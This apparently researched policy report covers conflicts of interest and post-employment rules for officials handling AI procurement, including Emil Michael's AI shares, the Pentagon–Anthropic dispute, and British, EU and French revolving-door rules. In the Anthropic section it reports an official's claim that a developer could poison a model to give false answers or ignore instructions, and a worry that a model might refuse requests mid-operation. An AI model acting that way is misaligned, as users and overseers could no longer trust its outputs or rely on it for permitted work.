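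In July 2026 OPM added War Force, a branch that recruits software engineers for the Pentagon. They will work inside military units and on the Pentagon AI office's seven priority projects, which include testing ways of fighting with AI and putting AI agents into command systems. OPM's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, says applicants must be citizens who can obtain a security clearance. OPM aims to attract hundreds of applicants but gave no number of posts. Engineers serve for up to two years, which the Pentagon can extend to four, according to *Pentagon Campaign Seeks Engineers for Defense AI and Software Modernization*.

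Most of these engineers won't be on leave from a company, so their conflict of interest is more likely to come from hoping for a job at one. Kupor expects many Tech Force members to have "fantastic private sector careers", and OPM publishes a list of companies that have agreed to consider them. An engineer comparing two AI models might judge the one from a partner company more leniently. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but researchers could look for it with the patent study's method, using companies outside the program as a comparison.

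### Borrowed academics and funded fellows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which typically keep paying them. Jason Matheny used it to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan ran a project on AI and cybersecurity.

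The complaint about this hire involves several links. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million, almost all its funding, from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design the limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025.

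In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz said there were reasonable concerns that such staff were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Moskovitz and claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside.

Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he worked in government, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the documents don't support a claim that Moskovitz paid for that work. Anthropic's letter, which came years after Buchanan joined the White House, shows that the company liked the policy but not that he adopted it for Anthropic's sake. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner itself points out that donors often support people who already agree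 with them.

Matheny later had a more direct link to Anthropic. In 2023, after leaving the White House to run the research organization RAND, he joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake in the role.

Foundations also pay for policy fellows, including some in Congress. Politico described one such program in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit. Fellows went to the Pentagon, the State Department and several Senate offices working on AI laws. One joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI.

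Blumenthal was proposing to require companies to have a license to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", so the proposal is a poor example of fellows serving Anthropic's interests.

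Levine also denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview.

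Senate offices said their members made the decisions, though Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Neither Cruz's published claims nor Politico's reporting identifies a decision that a fellow changed to benefit a funder. Comparing offices with and without fellows would not show whether fellows influenced decisions, because senators who already worry about AI are more likely to want a fellow.

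### Who pays and which rules apply

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Shares they may keep | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment 201 | The Army for reserve duty, a company for the civilian job | Army leaders, after a legal review of each task | All, unless Army lawyers order a sale | Section 208, confidential disclosure, no part in choosing vendors |
| Tech Force managers on leave | The agency | The agency | All, including company stock that arrives during the leave | Section 208, with a planned recusal from matters affecting the home company |
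| Other Tech Force and War Force staff | The agency | The agency or military unit | Same as other federal staff | Same as other federal staff |
| Loans under the 1970 act | The home institution, often with federal reimbursement | The agency | No general duty to sell | Section 208 |
| Funded fellows in Congress | A nonprofit | The congressional office | No general duty to sell | House or Senate rules; section 208 does not apply |

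Section 208 treats an employer's financial interests as the official's own, so it would have barred Buchanan from deciding on a grant to Georgetown. It did not cover the investments of a donor to one of Georgetown's research centers. Still, if Open Philanthropy supported people because they already worried about catastrophic risks, those people would probably have given the same advice even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

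Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. That rule would keep fellows with AI-focused funders off AI work, much as the Army's lawyers kept Sankar off it. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of who is behind a fellowship. Disclosure would let an office keep the fellow's expertise and let outsiders compare the fellow's advice with the funder's interests.

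Zwetsloot said he hoped the government would one day employ enough of its own experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by 10.7 percent between December 2024 and January 2026.

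## Emil Michael's AI shares and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael has far more say over what the Pentagon buys than the officers of Detachment 201, who may not choose the Army's vendors. As under secretary for research and engineering, he manages the department's dealings with AI companies, and for nearly eight months in that job he owned shares in one of them, Elon Musk's xAI. He also owned shares in Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, when he led the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic.

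Michael was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, according to Stanford Law School's *Emil Michael, JD ’98, Confirmed as Undersecretary of Defense*, and later invested in and advised technology companies. In March 2025, before the Senate voted on his nomination, Senator Warren (2025) wrote to him that she was concerned about his relationships with companies that might seek Pentagon contracts.

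| Date | Michael's shares | The Pentagon and the labs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Discloses xAI shares worth $500,000 to $1 million | |
| May 2025 | Holds xAI and Perplexity shares | Michael takes office |
| July 2025 | Holds both | Awards to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| December 18, 2025 | Gets a certificate that lets him defer tax on selling xAI | |
| December 22, 2025 | Holds both | Agreement to put xAI's models on the GenAI.mil portal |
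| January 9, 2026 | Sells xAI for $5 million to $25 million | Alarm over Anthropic after the raid on Venezuela earlier that month |
| End of February 2026 | Holds Perplexity | Trump and Hegseth act against Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Sells Perplexity shares | |
| August 2026 | | A judge rules for Anthropic; Grok and ChatGPT join GenAI.mil |

### What he promised to sell

In an ethics agreement signed on March 20, 2025, Michael promised to sell some investments within 90 days of his confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). These included shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla, and stakes in about twenty venture capital and other private funds, one of them from David Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures.

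Michael could keep other investments if he stayed out of matters that affected them. Pentagon ethics officials let him keep his interest in the AI chip maker Cerebras, for example, because they thought recusal would not substantially limit his ability to do his job. That reasoning would be hard to apply to xAI, since dealing with the leading AI labs was central to his job.

Perplexity was among the investments Michael could keep. He agreed to resign from his position there once the Senate confirmed him, but some of his shares had not yet vested. Perplexity had the right to buy these back for no more than he had paid, so it could benefit an incoming Pentagon official by letting him keep them. He promised to stay out of particular matters that would directly and predictably affect the value of his stake, unless he got a waiver. His disclosure valued the stake at $2 million to $10 million, according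 to Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*.

The agreement does not mention xAI or KQ Partners, the entity through which Michael held his xAI shares, so it sets no specific deadline for selling them. This is odd because he had to sell his Tesla shares within 90 days, and Tesla is much less involved in military AI. Private shares are harder to sell than listed ones, but he also promised to sell his stakes in private funds by the same deadline. His general promise to obey 18 U.S.C. 208, the conflict-of-interest law, still covered xAI.

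### What he made on xAI

Disclosure forms report the value of investments in broad ranges, so they can't show exactly how much Michael gained. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives both ranges for xAI: $500,000 to $1 million in March 2025, and $5 million to $25 million when he sold. The smallest possible gain combines the highest starting value with the lowest sale price, and the largest does the reverse:

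smallest gain = $5 million − $1 million = $4 million, or 400 percent

largest gain = $25 million − $0.5 million = $24.5 million, or 4,900 percent

The article's headline figure of $24 million is therefore close to the maximum, and a gain of $4 million would be equally consistent with the forms. Both figures measure the gain since the disclosure. Michael's total profit could be different, because the public doesn't know when he bought the shares or what he paid. The public also doesn't know who bought them from him.

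The Pentagon's business probably explains little of the rise. xAI was already worth tens of billions of dollars, and the July 2025 award was capped at $200 million. Military approval may still have made investors more confident in the company. The December agreement promised xAI access to a portal for three million military and civilian personnel, which could have been worth more in future sales than the award. But the agreement could not have raised Michael's price if he and the buyer had settled it before December 22.

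### What a certificate of divestiture does

A certificate of divestiture postpones the tax on a sale only if the official reinvests the proceeds in U.S. government obligations or diversified funds within 60 days, as the Office of Government Ethics (2025) explained in a certificate for Mike Huckabee, the ambassador to Israel. Without the postponement, an official whose shares had risen sharply would have a strong reason not to sell.

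For example, an official who paid $1 million for shares and sells them for $5 million would normally owe $800,000 at the top federal rate of 20 percent on long-term gains. With a certificate, she can put the whole $5 million into a diversified fund and pay no tax yet. For tax purposes, the fund counts as having cost her only $1 million, so she owes tax on the original gain when she sells it. Until then, she earns returns on the $800,000 she would have paid in tax.

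If Michael's xAI shares had cost him about what they were worth in March 2025, a certificate would have let him postpone between $800,000 and $4.9 million in tax at that rate. He would have had to reinvest by about March 10, 2026.

An official has to get the certificate before selling, so Michael had a financial reason to keep his shares until December 18. That doesn't explain why he got the certificate so late. The Office of Government Ethics' public index lists five certificates for him, numbered 116 to 119 and 297. The index has no dates, but Huckabee's certificate, number 76, dates from April 22, 2025. Michael's first four therefore probably came within a few months of that, and number 297 is consistent with December. If so, he had already used the process for other investments and could presumably have asked about xAI at the same time.

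The xAI shares may have been more complicated. *Certificates of Divestiture for Conflicting Property Held in a Legal Entity* (2025), which the ethics office published in August, advises agencies on requests involving assets that officials hold through a company or sell privately. Michael held his xAI shares through KQ Partners, and xAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so working out how to handle the sale could have taken months. Section 208 still required him to stay out of official matters affecting xAI until he had sold.

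### Whether he broke the law over xAI

The Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI four days after Michael received the certificate and 18 days before he sold the shares. The certificate stated that he would sell to comply with conflict-of-interest law, so he and the ethics office had already recognized that the shares were a problem before the announcement.

Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer who criticized Tech Force, said Michael's dealings sounded "pretty weird" and that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI, because the official would have "a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations". IBTimes UK reported that the Pentagon did not answer more specific questions.

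Both men could be right, because Painter was describing a risk and Michael could have avoided breaking the law by leaving xAI's business to someone else. But Parnell did not say that Michael had done so or had a waiver. The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by publishing Michael's recusal instructions and naming the people who negotiated and approved the xAI agreement.

If Michael did take a substantial part in the agreement without a waiver, he could have broken section 208 even if xAI got no special treatment. Darleen Druyun's crime likewise didn't depend on how hard she had bargained with Boeing. The available evidence doesn't suggest that xAI did better than its rivals. In July 2025 it received the same ceiling as the three other labs. Of those three, only Google appears in Michael's ethics agreement, through its parent company, Alphabet. Google's Gemini was also on GenAI.mil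 first. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), more than eight months after xAI's agreement and long after Michael had sold his shares.

### The break with Anthropic

The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March, Michael gave the All-In podcast his version of how this disagreement became a crisis, as recounted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

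In early January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the military had used its AI model, Claude, in the operation. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off access. Michael worried that Claude might refuse a request during the next operation and put troops at risk. He raised the problem with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Michael, the department's leaders then realized how much their classified work depended on Claude.

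Talks over the terms failed at the end of February. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its models for military work. Michael said on the podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to give false answers or ignore instructions.

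Michael also approached OpenAI, which reached a deal that Ma describes as similar to Anthropic's. The Pentagon also brought xAI into classified work and was trying to add Google. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which fits the six-month phase-out but also suggests that commanders did not think the model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic sued, and at a hearing in March, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "an attempt to cripple Anthropic", according to Gizmodo. In August 2026 she ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its stance. The ruling did not restore Anthropic's position in classified work, most of which had moved to other suppliers by September.

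### Whether his shares explain the dispute

*A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival*, a report from The Lever published in Jacobin in March 2026, described Michael as a central figure in the decision to blacklist Anthropic. It argued that his investments might give him a financial reason to steer contracts toward certain AI companies.

Michael's xAI shares are a weak explanation for the ban, because he sold them about seven weeks before Trump and Hegseth acted. He says he became alarmed about Anthropic only a few days before the sale. But if he was negotiating with Anthropic over its terms in late 2025, he owned part of a competitor at the time. A tougher line with Anthropic could then have helped xAI, and buyers might have paid more for xAI shares if they expected the talks to fail.

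Michael still owned Perplexity shares throughout the dispute, but Perplexity had much less to gain. It had no direct contract with the Pentagon, and its AI search engine was not an obvious replacement for Claude on classified networks. It could have gained elsewhere in government, because it had an agreement to offer its search engine to all federal agencies and Trump had ordered those agencies to stop using Anthropic. But Section 208 requires a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances, which prosecutors would have trouble showing here. Michael would have had to expect that agencies would replace Claude with Perplexity, that this would raise the private company's value, and that he could later sell his shares at the higher price.

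OpenAI gained more from the dispute than Perplexity did. Michael's ethics agreement lists cryptocurrency tokens in Tools for Humanity, a company run by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but no shares in OpenAI. Michael had advised Tools for Humanity and could keep his vested tokens. A Pentagon deal for OpenAI would not obviously raise the tokens' value, since the two companies are separate. Michael's connection to Altman might have made him more comfortable dealing with OpenAI, but so might OpenAI's position as one of the few companies able to replace Anthropic.

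Michael has denied any bias, saying that he wanted "all of them" on the same terms because he needed "redundancy". The need for a backup is a good reason to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google, and an official with no shares might have done the same. But it isn't a good reason to remove Anthropic, which left the Pentagon with one fewer supplier. To justify the designation, he had to rely on a separate argument, that Anthropic might interfere with its own models.

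Trump and Hegseth made the final decisions, which is evidence that Michael's investments didn't cause the ban. Both supported it publicly, and Hegseth would have had reason to object to a supplier's limits even if Michael had owned no AI shares. But Michael brought Hegseth the warning, and an adviser can influence a decision as much as the person who signs it. An investigator would want to know whether officials without AI shares had independently recommended the designation, or whether Hegseth had relied mainly on Michael.

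The judge's finding of retaliation suggests a different motive. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing their terms and criticizing them, they didn't need a financial reason to go as far as they did. This makes Michael's shares less necessary as an explanation, but it doesn't clear him, since a person can be angry with a company and also profit from its losses. If he had sold all his shares in May 2025, the dispute would probably still have happened, but the Pentagon wouldn't have had to defend his motives during it.

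Michael's influence over the labs now extends beyond purchasing. He sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, and said in an interview that the government could use export controls and other powers against labs that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. One such decision could cost a lab more than losing a $200 million award, so it would be just as important that the official making it owned no shares in the lab's competitors.

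### Michael Obadal and his Anduril shares

Michael Obadal, the Army's second-ranking civilian, faced a similar conflict of interest but gave up his shares before taking office. He had been a senior director at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, since January 2023. Anduril paid him $631,000 in salary and bonus during the period his disclosure covered, and he held vested stock units worth $250,000 to $500,000, according to ProPublica's *Michael Obadal*. He also had unvested units in the same range.

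Obadal's first ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) has also posted, was much like Michael's arrangement for Perplexity. In April 2025 Obadal agreed to forfeit his unvested Anduril units but planned to keep the vested ones and stay out of matters affecting the company.

Warren (2025) told Obadal in a letter that May that recusal was not enough. Anduril was taking over an Army headset program worth up to $22 billion, and it might reportedly go public if it won more Pentagon work. Obadal could cash in his units only after an event such as a listing or a sale of the company, so he had a stake in Anduril's general success as well as in particular contracts.

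Warren also pointed out that recusal doesn't cover general decisions. For example, the Army could make Anduril more valuable by spending more on drones and less on tanks. She quoted the ethics office's guidance that divestiture is "strongly preferred" because it removes the conflict completely. The same argument would have applied to Michael, whose job included speeding up the military's use of AI.

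In August, Obadal asked to change his agreement to give up all his Anduril equity. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47, and the Army swore him in on September 22, 2025 (Minadeo, 2025, *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*). The ethics office's index lists no certificate of divestiture for him. This would be consistent with his forfeiting the equity for nothing, which would have left him no gain to defer, but he could also have sold the units and paid the tax.

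| | Emil Michael | Michael Obadal |
|---|---|---|
| Main stakes | xAI, $500,000 to $1 million; Perplexity, $2 million to $10 million | Anduril, $250,000 to $500,000 vested |
| First plan | Keep Perplexity and recuse; no specific plan for xAI in the agreement | Keep vested units and recuse |
| When he gave up the shares | xAI after nearly eight months in office, Perplexity after about a year | Promised to do so a month before taking office |
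| Tax deferral | Certificate for xAI | No certificate listed |

Senators had more leverage over Obadal because he was still waiting for a vote when he changed his plan, while Michael had been in office since May. Obadal's case also shows that a senior Pentagon official can give up private shares before starting work, although Michael's investments were larger and more complicated.

Even without the shares, Obadal might favor Anduril out of loyalty or the hope of returning. For two years after his departure from Anduril, a Pentagon rule bars him from working on contracts and other specific matters in which the company is a party. Warren had asked for a four-year bar, which some earlier Pentagon officials accepted. Neither bar would stop him from shaping general drone policy.

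NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* reported that Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock in June 2026, on the day the company went public. SpaceX had won a $4.16 billion deal with the Space Force the month before, but it had no contracts with the Army. An Army spokesman said the holding was well below the limit under which officials may work on matters affecting a company whose shares they own. That limit is generally $15,000 for listed shares when the matter involves specific companies.

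The purchase is tiny compared with Michael's xAI stake, and Obadal would gain at most a few thousand dollars if the shares rose by a third. Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette of the Project On Government Oversight still called it "ethically untenable" for officials to invest in companies that do business with their agencies, and he wants a broad ban on officials trading stocks. In July the House passed a bill to stop representatives and senators from buying individual stocks, but Levinthal (2026) pointed out in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* that the bill does not cover the executive branch.

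## Post-employment rules in Britain, the European Union, France and Japan

Britain reviews each job individually, whereas American law sets fixed bans that apply automatically to departing officials. For two years after leaving office, former British ministers must ask for advice before taking up any appointment, and the reviewer sets conditions to suit that appointment. These conditions can be stricter than the American bans, but they are not legally binding.

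### How Britain vets a job

The Business Appointment Rules date from 1975 and apply to ministers and all crown servants, including civil servants, diplomats and the armed forces. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed applications from former ministers and the most senior officials. Its successors use the same tests, set out in the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*.

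The reviewer first asks whether the job could look like a reward for past favors. The reviewer then asks whether the former minister knows competitors' trade secrets, unannounced policy or other sensitive information that would give the employer an unfair advantage, and finally whether anything else connected with the person's old post is a reason for public concern. The reviewer weighs these concerns against the benefit of letting former ministers start a new career.

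One stated aim of the British rules is to counter suspicion that the "hope or expectation" of a job influenced a minister's decisions. This goes further than 18 U.S.C. 208, the American conflict-of-interest law, which doesn't apply until an official starts negotiating for a job. But a British reviewer considers the case only after the minister has left, and can't undo a decision influenced by the hope of a job.

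The reviewer can clear the job, attach conditions, recommend a delay of up to two years from the day the minister left office or, in exceptional cases, call the job "unsuitable". Former cabinet ministers normally wait three months before starting any job, and all former ministers are banned from lobbying the government for two years. The ban covers any communication meant to influence a decision, policy or contract, wherever it takes place, but not ordinary social or party contact.

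### Why the committee could not enforce its advice

ACOBA's advice had no basis in law, and the committee had little power to investigate. If a former minister ignored the advice, the committee could only report the facts to ministers in the Cabinet Office, who decided what to do, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. Lord Pickles, a former chair of the committee, called it "toothless". By June 2025 he was telling MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless", as Markson reported in *Revolving-doors shakeup* (2025).

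In its *Advisory Committee on Business Appointments 21st Report April 2020 to March 2024*, ACOBA had itself complained that breaking the rules had no demonstrable consequences. It also complained of having to spend scarce resources on unpaid roles unrelated to a person's time in office.

Several former ministers have broken the rules. James Heappey, a former armed forces minister, breached the duty to seek advice when he signed a contract with HPO Technologies, according to Army Technology's *Former UK Armed Forces Minister breached private sector job rules*. Lord Harrington broke the rules in 2021 and again after leaving office in 2022 (Civil Service World's *Former Tory minister rapped for ‘unambiguous’ breach of post-government employment rules*). In late 2024 the committee referred breaches by three former ministers to the Cabinet Office. One of the three, a former MP, said he could not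 remember receiving the committee's letter about the rules (Civil Service World's *Ex-ministers rapped over appointments failings*).

These cases include only the breaches that the committee found out about, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The committee had no means of checking whether former ministers who did apply were keeping to their conditions.

In the best-known lobbying scandal of the period, David Cameron, the former prime minister, joined the finance company Greensill after his two-year ban ended and lobbied the health secretary and the chancellor on its behalf during the pandemic. The Institute for Government judged this to be within the letter of the rules, so stronger enforcement would not have stopped him, though a longer ban might have.

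### Who does the work now

The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025, and divided its work. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus. The most senior civil servants and special advisers apply to the Civil Service Commission, an independent statutory body. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications from officials, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

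The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) considered 61 applications between the closure and the end of March 2026. Applications for low-risk jobs, such as unpaid posts, now use a short form. For other jobs, the applicant's old department checks the account of past dealings with the employer and suggests conditions. Magnus, the adviser, aims to give provisional advice within 20 working days and has nearly always done so. His annual report includes figures on how quickly he gave advice, but not on how many former ministers kept to their conditions.

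If a former minister breaks the rules, Magnus writes to them and usually publishes the letter. He may also tell the prime minister. The only new penalty is for serious breaches, after which the prime minister "may ask" former ministers to repay their severance, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the change.

Severance is three months' ministerial salary, or about £17,000 for a cabinet minister. That is small compared with what a technology company can pay, and the government may have trouble recovering it. The Institute for Government says the government cannot require repayment without new legislation. Baroness Anderson responded for the government in *Business Interests* (2025) that it expects ministers to sign waivers confirming that they will repay. When an MP asked how a serious breach differs from an ordinary one, Thomas-Symonds replied in *Public Sector*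 (2025) that the government handles such issues case by case.

Officials don't face even this penalty. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission's *Compliance with the Business Appointment Rules* found that Samantha Jones had broken the rules over four short pieces of consultancy work after she left Downing Street in 2022. By the time of the finding, she was back in government as permanent secretary, the top civil servant, at the health department. Jones accepted the finding and apologized the same day. The Commission had praised her openness about the matter, so the case may be better evidence that an honest person can easily overlook the rules than that officials deliberately evade them.

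*The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned when it closed that restructuring alone was not enough. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards body, recommended that the Cabinet Office explore penalties, including some for employers, and publish a register of serious breaches. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that legal experts thought the rules would be unenforceable without criminal sanctions. But the commission feared that a punitive system would deter talented people from joining the public sector, a concern that former Pentagon officials also raised with Levine and colleagues.

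Penalizing employers might work better than penalizing individuals. A company that sells to the government has far more to lose than three months of a minister's pay, and it keeps the e-mails that would show whether a new adviser had followed the restrictions on him. The Civil Service Commission was separately reviewing the rules for officials and planned to finish by autumn 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*.

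### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

Rishi Sunak resigned as prime minister in July 2024. In the autumn of 2025, shortly before it closed, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments cleared him to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

Sunak had dealt with both companies in office, though not equally. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic records one roundtable in May 2023 that included the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. The government's agreement with the company to explore using its models in public services came after Sunak left office.

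Microsoft was a much bigger supplier. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job there put government spending under the latest agreement with the company at about £1.4 billion a year. As prime minister, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain, but his government also passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business. That law is some evidence against a bargain between him and the company.

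The committee concluded that neither job could reasonably be seen as a reward. It relied on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it about decisions on each company, which can't reveal a favor to the whole industry. Sunak hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the committee accepted that such initiatives could have benefited Anthropic directly or indirectly. But they would have benefited its competitors just as much, and Sunak could have pursued them because he believed in testing AI models, not because he wanted a job at an AI company.

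The conditions were almost identical for the two companies. For two years from his last day in office, Sunak could not:

- lobby the British government for the company, or use his government contacts to help it
- advise the company on the terms or subject of a bid or contract that was with the government or related directly to its work
- go beyond advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister
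- initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf

He also may never use privileged information from his time in office.

The second condition is stricter than any rule Anna Cole, the imaginary American general, would face at Lab B. She could help the lab plan an Army bid from behind the scenes on her first day, while Sunak could not help Anthropic with a British bid at all. The committee added the ban on initiating contact because it thought any approach from a former prime minister would look like lobbying, whatever he said.

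Both companies promised in writing to keep his role separate from lobbying, and Anthropic said its policy staff would deal with the government instead. Outsiders could not easily check whether the companies kept to this. If a former prime minister tells a company's leadership how ministers tend to judge a large technology purchase, that advice could be seen as general strategy or as help with a future bid.

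The two-year conditions on Sunak expired in July 2026, about nine months after he took the jobs. He still may not use privileged information, and because MPs may not do paid lobbying, he still can't lobby for either company while he sits in Parliament.

Anthropic has hired others from the same circle. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, joined its external affairs team in May 2025, a year after he left government (ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025)). In its advice letter, the committee worried about his contacts in business as well as in government, because the job involved finding new partners for Anthropic across Europe. Matt Clifford, who had advised the government on AI, later became the company's managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* objected that British startups would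 compete for contracts against someone who had every important official's telephone number. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't identify any contract he influenced. Still, the reviewer considers each application separately, and the tests don't address the implications of one lab employing a former prime minister, his chief of staff and his AI adviser.

### George Osborne at OpenAI

George Osborne was Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, or finance minister, from 2010 to 2016. In December 2025 he became head of OpenAI for Countries, a program that helps governments develop AI, according to Euronews' *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (2025). He works from London with governments around the world on computing capacity, worker training, AI in public services and safety standards, according to Peers' *OpenAI Lands Its British Politician*.

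The rules stopped applying to Osborne in the summer of 2018, more than seven years before he took the job at OpenAI. He therefore did not have to seek advice before accepting it, and he was free to lobby British ministers to buy OpenAI's products from his first day.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because his budget secrets are now useless, the Conservatives have lost power, and few of the people he promoted can still do him a favor. He keeps a famous name and an understanding of how finance ministries decide to spend money. OpenAI would find both useful in thirty countries, and no cooling-off period of reasonable length would remove them.

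The rules had also proved weak while they still applied to Osborne. In 2017 the Evening Standard, a London newspaper, announced him as its editor before the committee had given its advice. The committee criticized him, but he took the job.

### British officers who join contractors

The magazine Prospect reviewed almost a decade of filings and found more than 120 applications from former senior officers, civil servants and politicians to take paid jobs with companies that held or were seeking Ministry of Defence contracts. Like GAO's payroll counts, this figure shows how common the moves are but not whether they influenced a purchase.

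The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to vet the most senior officers' applications to take outside jobs. Since it closed, the Ministry of Defence has judged these applications itself. The ministry's *Business Appointment Application* (2026) concerns Lieutenant General Sir Charles Stickland, a former chief of joint operations who joined the computing company DXC Technology. The ministry considered his decisions in office and the influence he might offer the company, much as ACOBA would have done.

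The ministry publishes only a short entry for less senior officers. Major General Richard Clements, its director of basing and infrastructure, went to Mitie, a company that maintains buildings and military sites. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD business appointment rules* (2026) gives November 13, 2025 as the start of his new job and December 23 as the day he left the service. The entry gives no reason for the overlap, but he may have been using up his leave. The ministry told him not to use information from his service that outsiders couldn't get.

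The ministry's top civilians still get an outside review. Paul Lincoln, its former second permanent secretary, had to apply to the Civil Service Commission before he advised the data company Quantexa (Civil Service Commission's *Lincoln, Paul*). A general leaving the same ministry would apply to the ministry itself. The ministry knows best which contracts a general worked on, but it also employs many of his former colleagues, some of whom will be applying for similar jobs in a few years.

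### The European Defence Agency and Airbus

An agency that vets its own people can make serious mistakes. Jorge Domecq ran the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments plan and pay for joint military projects, from 2015 until January 2020. Later that year he became head of public affairs at Airbus in Spain and a strategic adviser to Airbus Defence and Space, one of Europe's largest arms makers.

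For two years after leaving, the agency's staff must get its approval for a new job. The agency can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests, a power ACOBA lacked. The agency approved both of Domecq's jobs, with conditions.

The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on her own initiative and published her findings in July 2021. She concluded that the agency should have forbidden Domecq from becoming an adviser at Airbus because the conflict of interest was clear. She also found that the conditions it imposed were too weak for someone with his former responsibilities, and that the agency could not monitor whether he followed them. Domecq had started work at Airbus before the agency gave its permission.

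O'Reilly called this maladministration, the term for bad practice by an EU body. She could not reverse the approval, and she recommended that in future the agency forbid such moves where the conflict is clear and tell senior staff in advance what it would forbid. The agency accepted her recommendations. She did not investigate whether Domecq had favored Airbus while he ran the agency, and made no finding that he had.

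### France's criminal ban

Article 432-13 of France's penal code covers officials who supervised a private company, made contracts with it, gave an opinion on those contracts or proposed decisions about its business. For three years afterward, it is a crime for them to work for the company, advise it or take a stake in it, though they may buy its shares if it is listed on a stock exchange. The ban extends to other companies that share at least 30 percent of its capital. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000, which a court can raise to twice the proceeds of the offense.

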